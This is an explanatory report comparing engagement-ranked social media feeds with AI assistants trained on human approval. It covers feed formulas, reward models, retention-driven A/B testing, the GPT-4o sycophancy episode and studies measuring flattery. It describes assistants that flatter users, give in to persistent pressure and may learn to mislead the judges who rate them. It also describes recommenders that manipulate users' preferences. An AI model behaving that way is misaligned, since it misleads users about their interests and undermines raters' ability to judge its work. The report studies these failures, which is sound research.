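# Differences between social media feed ranking and AI assistants trained on human approval

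## How feeds and assistants are trained, and why they are compared

Social media feeds and AI assistants are both trained on people's reactions to them. A feed is the stream of posts that X, Facebook or TikTok shows when someone opens the app. A ranking algorithm orders those posts for each user, mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent, whatever the reason for it. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that writes text in response to what a user types. Its developer trains it partly on approval, meaning explicit favourable judgements of its responses by paid raters or users.

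Many people think social media feeds gave users what they clicked on and left many of them worse off. Some critics expect AI assistants to cause similar harm by telling people what they like to hear. How much we can learn about assistants from feeds depends on what the two systems have in common, starting with how each turns human reactions into a score.

### How a feed ranks posts

X's feed is the best documented, because the company (then Twitter) published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and has released newer versions since. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the path of a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the default "For You" timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Models then score each candidate, filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe,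 and a last stage mixes in advertisements.

Engagement enters at the scoring stage. For every candidate, a neural network estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score as

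S = Σ wₖ pₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement and wₖ is its weight. In 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5. The trade site Social Media Today lists several more, including 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with and 0.005 for watching at least half of a video.

The table compares two posts and, for simplicity, counts only likes and replies. The last column uses the weights X published in August 2026, when it cut the reply weight to 5.

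| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0.050 + 0.135 = 0.185 | 0.050 + 0.050 = 0.10 |
| B | 2% | 3% | 0.010 + 0.405 = 0.415 | 0.010 + 0.150 = 0.16 |

Post B ranks higher than Post A under both sets of weights, even though A is five times as likely to get a like. A would rank higher only if a reply weighed less than four times as much as a like. Li and Gao point out that estimating the probabilities is a forecasting task, but the platform sets the weights by judging what each reaction is worth.

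The weights multiply the predicted chance that one viewer will act, and the formula contains no count of the likes a post already has. People often misread the weights as an exchange rate between actual likes and actual replies. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August 2026 code, rebuts one such claim, that one report of a post cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the total, so the 13.5 for a reply partly reflects how seldom people reply. It does not show that Twitter thought a reply 27 times as valuable as a like.

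The formula does not account for why someone reacts, so a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. Users can push back by tapping "not interested in this", because the formula subtracts for predicted negative feedback. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, welcomed the size of that penalty in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). He was also glad that Twitter did not seem to raise a post's score when users merely paused over it, because people pause over trash they would never choose to share. According to JOPR, however, the current version now adds 0.004 to the score for each predicted second of viewing.

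Outsiders know much more about the formula than about the predictions that go into it. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depended on models, lists or settings missing from the 2025 release. X published far more in August 2026, but Sweta Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it still held back the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

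Other platforms differ mainly in what they count. In a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that Facebook combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and that YouTube predicts how long a person will watch. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time, with a strong bonus for videos that people watch to the end.

### How approval trains an assistant

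An AI assistant starts as a language model that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. It can produce a helpful answer, a rude one or a list of further questions, and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers usually give it that tendency through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly.

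The reward model comes from comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same request, a and b, and picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer fits a model that assigns every response a number r, adjusting it until the gaps between the numbers match the choices as well as possible under the rule

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the two responses have equal scores, the rule predicts an even split. A gap of 0.5 means a 62% chance that a rater prefers a, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

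Next, the assistant writes responses to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant moves far from the model it started as, because the scores are reliable only for text similar to what the raters judged.

The assistant's behaviour depends heavily on the strength of that penalty. Suppose people ask for an opinion on a business plan, and raters prefer warm praise to a response that points out a flaw in 62% of comparisons. The reward model will score the praise about 0.5 higher. If the assistant gave each response half the time before this training, the mathematically optimal policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the starting odds of praise by e^(0.5/β). At β = 1, the assistant praises 62% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences.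 At β = 0.1, the odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and it praises more than 99% of the time. These numbers are invented, but in general a weak preference among raters can become near-uniform behaviour in the assistant. If the plan is bad, the result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Human approval is one of several rewards used to train assistants in 2026. Others include automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and grades that other models give against written principles. An approval-trained assistant is therefore a language model whose training rewards responses that people judged favourably, usually alongside other rewards.

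### The argument from precedent

Feeds and assistants thus share a basic design. In each, one model predicts how people will react, and an optimizing procedure favours whatever that model scores highest. The argument that assistants will go the way of feeds needs more than a shared design, though. It rests on three claims about feeds, each of which has to hold for approval as well:

1. The stand-in premise: developers cannot directly measure what users value, so they optimize something measurable in its place.
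2. The divergence premise: strong optimization drives the stand-in and the thing users value apart.
3. The profit premise: the stand-in earns money, so companies keep it even after they learn of the damage.

Feed ranking works largely by optimising a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. A company may want satisfied users, advertising revenue, or even a healthy public debate. As Narayanan explains, none of these goals is much help when software must choose a post for one person at one moment, because nobody can trace the long-term effect of that single choice. Engagement, however, can be measured for every post. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls the resulting gap functional misalignment: the system predicts behaviour, as its designers intended, but behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want, need or value. A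 rater's choice between two assistant responses is likewise a measurable stand-in for whether the response did the person any good, which is harder to measure.

Engagement would never have caught on as a stand-in for value if it had been useless from the start, so the divergence between the two needs more explaining. Across ordinary posts, engagement may track value fairly well. But a post reaches the top of a ranking partly because people value it and partly because something else inflates its numbers, such as a headline that promises more than the article delivers. The more strongly a system selects for top posts, the more of this inflation it is likely to pick up. Creators then notice what does well and make more of it. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, and Narayanan reports that clickbait thumbnails, often sexualized, became ubiquitous. In response, YouTube switched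 to ranking by expected watch time.

Better weights alone may not solve the problem. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election and tried 2,083 different ways of weighting engagement. The advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources grew in 74.3% of them. Li and Gao attribute this to adding reactions together, which lets a post that few people will answer thoughtfully make up the difference with quick likes and reposts. Because this is a simulation, and a source's credibility differs from its value to a reader, the result supports the divergence premise only by analogy. It does suggest that the form of a score can matter more than its weights. A reward model also reduces a response to one number, and charm may similarly make up for a missing fact.

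Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked on ranking at social media companies, argues that executives care about engagement mostly as a means to retention, the rate at which users come back over days, weeks or months. Companies measure retention with A/B tests, which compare how randomly chosen groups of users respond to different versions of a product. By his account, ranking a feed by engagement instead of showing the newest posts first typically raises the number of daily users by 1% to 9% over the long run, and users spend 10% to 99% more time on the platform. These gains give companies a strong reason to keep ranking by engagement. But low-quality content often drives people away, so the profit motive can also be a reason not to maximize engagement. Cunningham notes that when YouTube switched to ranking by watch time, clicks fell at first and long-run retention rose.

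Commercial pressure corrects a stand-in measure such as engagement only where it promotes content that makes people leave. According to Cunningham, hyper-partisan politics and abuse often keep people on a platform, and demoting them often drives users away. Companies still demote some of this material, but they do so on principle or because advertisers and regulators object, not to retain users. X also kept the basic form of its score, a weighted sum of predicted engagement, when it replaced its prediction model and changed the weights between 2023 and 2026.

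The equivalent worry about assistants is that flattery may bring people back. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues wrote of sycophancy that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement", as quoted in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), an NPR report. There is also some evidence against this, since OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after users complained of its flattery.

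### Who makes the comparison, and who doubts it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), before ChatGPT existed. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarizes his general thesis that no one can write down a complete and correctly weighted list of what people want, so a machine that pursues any fixed list will eventually go wrong. He gave feeds as an example of this already happening. He argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does best if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to push users towards extremes. Russell then asked his readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

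In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called social media feeds misaligned AI, meaning AI that optimizes for something other than what people really want. He wrote that feeds capture users' short-term preferences very well and keep them scrolling by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". He had earlier tweeted that algorithmic feeds were the first large-scale misaligned AIs. Jasmine Sun, who quotes the tweet at jasmi.news, thinks the same incentives made a sycophantic assistant inevitable, because most people choose to be enabled and companies profit from enabling them. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told NPR that chatbots and social media both rely on addictive, personalized feedback loops.

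Altman claims that feeds exploit a weakness users already have, while Russell claims that feeds change the users. Russell's claim is much harder to establish, and zdgroff, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for evidence of it in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). The writer accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes but doubted that existing ones did, because making people more predictable is difficult and would gain an algorithm very little compared with showing them what they already like to click. The writer also found the claim ambiguous, since someone who discovers a new channel and watches ten of its videos may have wanted such videos all along and only just learned that the channel exists.

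X's published formula supports the sceptic's view. Every term in the score predicts what a viewer will do with a post, and no term rewards the system for what the viewer will be like next month. Such a feed can still change people, but only as a side effect. The same is not true of a system trained to maximize engagement over a long period. One reply to the forum question pointed to a Facebook experiment that used a method like this to decide when to send notifications. Russell later worked with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on a study which, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, found that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and mood. Their experiments used simulated users, so they show what such training encourages but not how often it has happened on real platforms. The argument from precedent does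 not need Russell's stronger claim, because Altman's version, if it is true, already satisfies the divergence premise.

Another objection is that feeds do harm but are a poor model of the alignment problem. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Altman that feeds are perfectly well aligned with the companies that run them. He argued that everyone knows how to build a feed that serves users better and why companies don't, but that getting a very capable AI to do what people want is far harder because nobody knows how to do it. He quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who thinks Altman's example leaves the wrong impression. Lifland worries more that developers will be unable to give a superintelligent system any goal at all than that they will give it a short-sighted one. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, answered that aligning a system with people's long-term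 wishes is a special case of aligning it with any goal, so he saw nothing wrong with Altman's target.

Mowshowitz's point is a good argument against using feeds to illustrate AI risk in general. It is weaker against the narrower comparison with approval training, where both kinds of problem may be present. A company may profit from flattery and tolerate it. It may also sincerely want an honest assistant but be unable to tell from raters' choices which pleasant answers were honest.

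Narayanan's work suggests a more basic reservation about using feeds as a precedent for assistants. He thinks the software, the users and the people who write the posts jointly produce many of the problems blamed on feed algorithms. US politicians, for example, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. In a private conversation with an assistant, no authors compete for reach, so feeds are poor evidence about assistants to the extent that their harm came from that competition. Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) is outright optimistic. It argues that AI can let software respond to what people say about themselves as well as what they click, which would make assistants a remedy for the problems with feeds.

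### What counts as harm

These writers have various harms in mind, from lost evenings to the collapse of democracies, so a comparison needs one standard for both systems. Throughout this report, harm means a loss by the standard of what users would endorse on reflection, including losses they never notice. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it at breakfast is aware of the harm. But a person who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant, puts his savings into it and later blames the economy has suffered a larger harm without realizing it.

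Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a formal model of how people's behaviour can conflict with their considered views. In the model, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarized, a user has an impulsive self that makes choices now and a reflective self that may regret them later. The effect of maximizing engagement depends on the content. Some kinds are like junk food, where consuming more makes the experience worse, and others are not. Heavy use therefore doesn't prove harm, and the business plan example shows that a satisfied user may still have been harmed.

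This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a person would endorse on reflection. Researchers have to approximate it by asking people afterwards or by checking an answer against facts the person would have wanted to know. The definition also leaves out harms to other people and society unless users would object to them on reflection. Mowshowitz raises the case of a feed that matches each user's true preferences so well that everybody spends too much time on it and makes too few friends.

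Most differences between feeds and assistants have no bearing on harm in this sense. For example, it does not matter by itself that feeds mainly show video and assistants mainly write text. A difference matters only if it alters one of the premises, by making the measure a better or worse guide to what users value, changing how far optimization can drive the two apart, or changing what a company earns by leaving things as they are. The same difference can both help and harm users. Asking people to judge a response, instead of recording what they click, may bring the measure closer to what they value, but it also rewards the assistant for winning over the judge.

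## Clicks compared with judgements of a response

The argument from precedent is weaker for assistants if approval measures what users value better than engagement does.

Engagement and approval differ less than people often claim. Both can be measured for a single item, since platforms log clicks, replies and viewing time for each post. Platforms also ask users what they think. The like button is a crude way of doing this, and many large platforms run surveys as well.

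### What platforms already ask their users

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven said they already used survey answers about individual posts. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether a post was worth their time. The platform asks a small random sample of viewers, trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher and co-author of the paper, pointed out in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that this is the same technology as predicting clicks. He thought no large platform had ranked by engagement alone since about 2015. Ravi Iyer, another co-author and a former Meta employee,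 added that engagement still dominates the ranking formulas.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a case in which survey ratings and engagement rose together. The company asked viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well a video matched their interests. When its older rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2%. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

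Survey answers are scarce and hard to predict. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Results also depend on wording, so "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" get different answers, and on a five-point scale it is hard to get any answer except 4 or 5. Still, even a little deliberate feedback can be very useful. Facebook found in 2022 that its users gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it ranked posts partly by the predicted chance that a user would dismiss them, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

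The two systems therefore differ mainly in how deliberate the typical signal is and who gives it. Someone who pauses over a photograph of a car crash isn't trying to tell the platform anything. Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions like this are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person. They are also easier to predict, so a system trained on behaviour learns them best. A rater comparing two responses has at least stopped to think about which is better. But the rater is often a stranger judging somebody else's conversation, whereas clicks on a feed come from the person the feed is for.

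### Why longer use need not mean more value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how users' behaviour can mislead a platform. The platform in the model aims to make its users better off, so the profit motive plays no part in the result. Its only limitation is that it can measure how long people stay but not how much they benefit.

The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at one item after another. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item it remains interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self cares only whether the current item is tempting, which it is with probability p. If the item is tempting, the user goes on to the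 next one regardless of what the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, by analogy with potato chips.

A visit then has two parts. The user wants to see 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to tempt. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the parts together gives

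expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A rise in either q or p makes visits longer. A rise in q also makes them more valuable, as long as v is greater than W, while a rise in p makes them less valuable. The table shows the results for four invented feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Average items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
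| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

An interesting feed and one that is just hard to stop scrolling can produce visits of the same length, but only the interesting one does the user any good. A platform that measured only the length of visits could not tell them apart.

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. The platform would see engagement climb steadily as p rose to 5/6, but above that the user would lose more from a visit than they gained and would suddenly delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the feed with the longest visits leaves the user with no net benefit.

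Moreishness is not always bad, since tempting items may also be better. Suppose that in the example v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user does best when p is about 0.55 and visits last about six items. The longest visits last about 14 or 15 items, but by that point the value to the user has again dropped to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide up to a point, which may be why platforms came to trust it.

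A platform could use surveys to find out how moreish its content is. It could ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they did stay. The gap is p/(1 − p), from which the platform can work out the moreishness. This is the best theoretical case for approval over clicks, because surveys record what people want on reflection.

But this model assumes that a user's reflective self always knows the average value of the content and only fails to act on that knowledge, as when someone eats too many chips. Asking users for a judgement deals with this impulsiveness, but not with mistakes. Someone who has been told that a weak business plan is brilliant can reflect for as long as he likes and still give the response full marks.

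### What X's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how far clicks and considered wishes differ in practice, which the model does not specify. They studied Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users, who took part 1,730 times in all. Each time, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for the user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user read both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

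People wanted the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers). For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the latest political tweets. Yet the algorithm had a large effect on behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues cite a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016, who saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

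Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user had said they wanted to see each one. The top ten contained less anger and less partisanship. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side, while tweets attacking the other side remained. Asking people what they wanted thus removed a good deal of outrage but also increased agreement with their views, even though no AI assistant was involved. There may have been few civil tweets from the other side among the twenty. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, users were just as satisfied and the tilt towards their own side disappeared.

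In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using people's general values. They surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024, using a standard psychological inventory of 19 values such as tolerance and hedonism. They also collected each user's algorithmic "For You" feed and their feed of followed accounts. Posts from followed accounts tended to fit the user's values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with them.

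The cause seems to be replies. The team's explainer, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East), reports that people mostly like posts that fit their values and often reply to posts that don't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies were responsible, but Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait. He said in August 2026 that X had recently multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by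 friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

More deliberate signals are not always better. A furious reply takes more thought and effort than a like, but it is a worse guide to what the person wants to see because it doesn't express a favourable judgement, as a like does. Approval is favourable by definition, which gives it an advantage over engagement in general, though not over likes.

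Ranking feeds by better signals has not so far changed people's lives much. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. It assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, which, for example, promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. Dislike of the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The alternative feeds followed the researchers' ideas of good content, not the users' own, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about how far better signals alone would reduce the harm people blame on feeds.

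### Who judges an assistant's responses

Approval comes from several kinds of judge, and they make different mistakes.

Paid raters compare responses according to written guidelines, which can put accuracy before charm, and their employer can give them time to look things up. Google has long used such raters to grade search results, with a guide that Stray says is about 200 pages long. But raters seldom know the situation of the person who asked, and they don't have to live with the advice. For example, a rater comparing two replies to a man who wants to leave his wife can tell which reads better, but not much else.

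Of all the forms of approval, a thumbs-up is the most similar to a social media like. Users who press it know their own situation much better than hired raters do, and may even know whether the last piece of advice worked. However, they press it only when they feel like it, so the ratings come from an unrepresentative minority, and they usually press it within moments of reading the response. They also have no guidelines requiring them to mark down a response for flattering them.

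A language model that grades responses against written principles can penalise flattery, which a flattered user is unlikely to do, and it can grade millions of responses at low cost. But it may miss the same problems as the assistant it is grading, especially if both learned from similar data.

Automatic checks don't depend on anyone's opinion, so an assistant can't pass them by pleasing people. The checks can still be incomplete. For example, a program can pass every test and have a security hole that the tests don't cover.

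### Why judges reward agreement

A rater who cannot check a response has to judge it by what he already believes, which is reasonable. If he is right about 90% of the questions he sees and always prefers the response that agrees with him, he rewards the truth 90% of the time and his own mistakes the other 10%. An assistant trained on his choices scores highest by agreeing with him even when he is wrong, which is sycophancy. Hiring more raters helps only if their mistakes differ, because most raters will still reward a misconception that most people share.

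In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of writing task. In the existing human preference data they examined, people were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one, and optimizing responses against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

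Later work still finds the effect, but a smaller one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyses three large collections of human choices. Preferred responses were a little more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree varied with the subject, how open the user seemed and how the raters worked. A small average preference can still matter a great deal if the developer optimizes hard for it, as in the business plan example in the previous section.

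Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the usual explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They point out that researchers had generally blamed preference training for sycophancy without checking whether models were sycophantic before it. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, testing the copies that developers had released from every stage of training. The table gives the results of one test, which measures how often a model sides with an opinion the user has stated. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50%.

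| Model | After learning to continue text | After copying example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training had little effect on sycophancy in two of the models but raised it by 7.2 points in Tülu 3. Across all three tests, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. OLMo 3 became more agreeable about matters of opinion even though the reward in that stage did not depend on human approval.

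Yang and colleagues show convincingly that approval is not the only source of sycophancy. Their evidence is less convincing as a defence of approval in commercial assistants. All three models they studied are small, and their preference training used methods that learn directly from pairs of responses, without the separate reward model used in RLHF. The models were also trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs. Many of those answers were written by other AI models that had gone through preference training, so raters' tastes may have influenced the example answers too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. They found that, in all three models' preference data, the preferred response in a pair leaned further towards sycophancy on average than the rejected one.

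The most likely explanation is that models pick up agreeable habits from the text they learn to imitate, and that training on human approval often fails to remove these habits and sometimes makes them worse. The origin matters to developers because replacing the raters would not be enough if the model already had the habit before they started work.

### How sycophantic assistants are in 2026

Crude sycophancy, such as retracting a correct answer when the user objects, has become rare. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small run of an older test for it on four recent models. The rate was zero in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, question type and prompt.

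*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations, in which an AI system played a user who holds a mistaken or one-sided view and keeps pressing for support over five messages. In one conversation, the user is worried about a performance review and wants help to justify manipulating the data from an A/B test. A judging model then checked whether the assistant had given in, praised the user too much or buried its real conclusion. Across 390 such conversations, the failure rates of eight widely used models ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% of those the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply, which helps explain why single-question tests miss them.

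These figures show that current assistants will often give way to a persistent user, but they are not estimates of how often assistants flatter people in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote each scenario twice and, where they could, kept a version that one of the models had failed. They also escalated the pressure on purpose.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut the sycophancy failure rate to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the models evidently could stick to accurate answers but did not do so by default. The same instruction also made them colder. In separate conversations that tested whether an assistant acknowledged the user's feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth avoided this and still cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested. Raters therefore have some reason to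 reward kind answers, but they may also reward the agreement that comes with the kindness, which users would not want.

Greater capability has not reliably solved the problem of sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini on 350 adversarial prompts, scoring sycophancy from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, though considerably more capable in other ways, averaged 1.42. Both scores are low, but the generation between them did worse.

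### When a judge can tell good from bad

Replacing clicks with approval should remove much of the incentive to provoke outrage. People click on things that infuriate them but rarely rate them highly, which is why the re-sorted Twitter feeds contained less anger. However, approval adds an incentive to flatter. Whether it is a better signal than clicks depends on whether the judge can see what is wrong with a bad response.

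People judge a response well when its quality is easy to see. A user can tell whether a joke is funny, whether a letter has the right tone, or whether a recipe uses only what is in the fridge. A rater who has read an article can tell whether a summary leaves out the main point. Automatic checks can verify answers to many problems in mathematics and programming, including some that few raters could solve. For these tasks, approval or a correctness check is clearly a better measure of value than a click.

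Judges are unreliable when a response's quality becomes clear only later, or only to an expert. Medical advice, a legal strategy or an investment plan can sound excellent and be wrong. A long research report may contain one invented fact that would take an afternoon to find. In these cases a high rating can mislead, because it looks like evidence that the user was well served. As assistants take on longer and more specialized work, more of their output will be hard to judge in this way, unless developers find ways to check it without relying on a rater's impression. A capable assistant may also learn to write responses that mislead the judge.

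Personal advice is hard to judge for a different reason: the judge has usually heard only one side. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister supplies all the facts and then decides whether the assistant's reply was fair. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, assistants gave in most often in conversations about family and friends, and least often in those about science and technology.

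## Rewarding single responses and choosing models by retention

People usually rate an assistant one response at a time. Habits take days or weeks to form, so training on these ratings doesn't reward an assistant for making anyone dependent on it. But companies also shape an assistant by testing several versions on real users and releasing the one that does best, judged partly by how many users come back.

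### The inner and outer loops

The inner loop trains the assistant on single responses. The developer takes a conversation from a large collection, the assistant writes the next response, and a reward model scores it. The next training example is another conversation from the same collection regardless of what the assistant writes, so the assistant gets no credit for what a user does next.

Suppose someone asks how to fix a leaking tap. A complete answer scores 8 out of 10, and the person leaves to fix the tap. A response that gives half the answer and hints at a trick plumbers don't share scores 6, but the person stays to ask two more questions. The inner loop compares the two scores and favours the complete answer.

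The outer loop is the company's choice of which version to release. Developers train candidates with different data, rewards and instructions, compare the most promising ones in an A/B test, and build the next round on the winner. If the test counts return visits, the outer loop favours any behaviour that brings people back, even if no training step rewarded it.

The outer loop is a weaker optimizer than the inner loop, because it chooses from a handful of versions while the inner loop makes a vast number of small adjustments. But its effects can add up. Suppose a company tests five versions at a time, and retention and flattery have a correlation of 0.3 across versions. If both traits follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on retention and 0.35 above it on flattery. After eight such rounds, each starting from the last winner, flattery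 will have risen by almost three standard deviations, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering assistant. These numbers are invented, and real tests are noisy, which slows the drift.

Feeds have the same two loops. In the inner loop, a model learns to predict a user's reactions to one post, and the post's ranking score is a weighted sum of those predictions. In the outer loop, engineers try new weights and features in A/B tests and keep the ones that improve retention, even if clicks fall. At Facebook, for example, headlines that exaggerated or withheld information drew many clicks, but in most experiments people came back more when the company demoted posts with such headlines.

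The reassuring argument would therefore have applied to feeds too. A feed scores each post only on the user's next reaction to it, yet ranking by engagement increases daily users over the long run, so scoring one item at a time evidently does not stop a product from becoming a habit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both loops went wrong together when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest account, a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Since early 2023, OpenAI had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which some staff found controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

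The April update changed the inner loop by adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave in ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI was already combining several rewards, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users liked a response. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

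Engineers produced many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a few that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B tests that followed. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the tests liked HH's responses better and were likelier to return each day.

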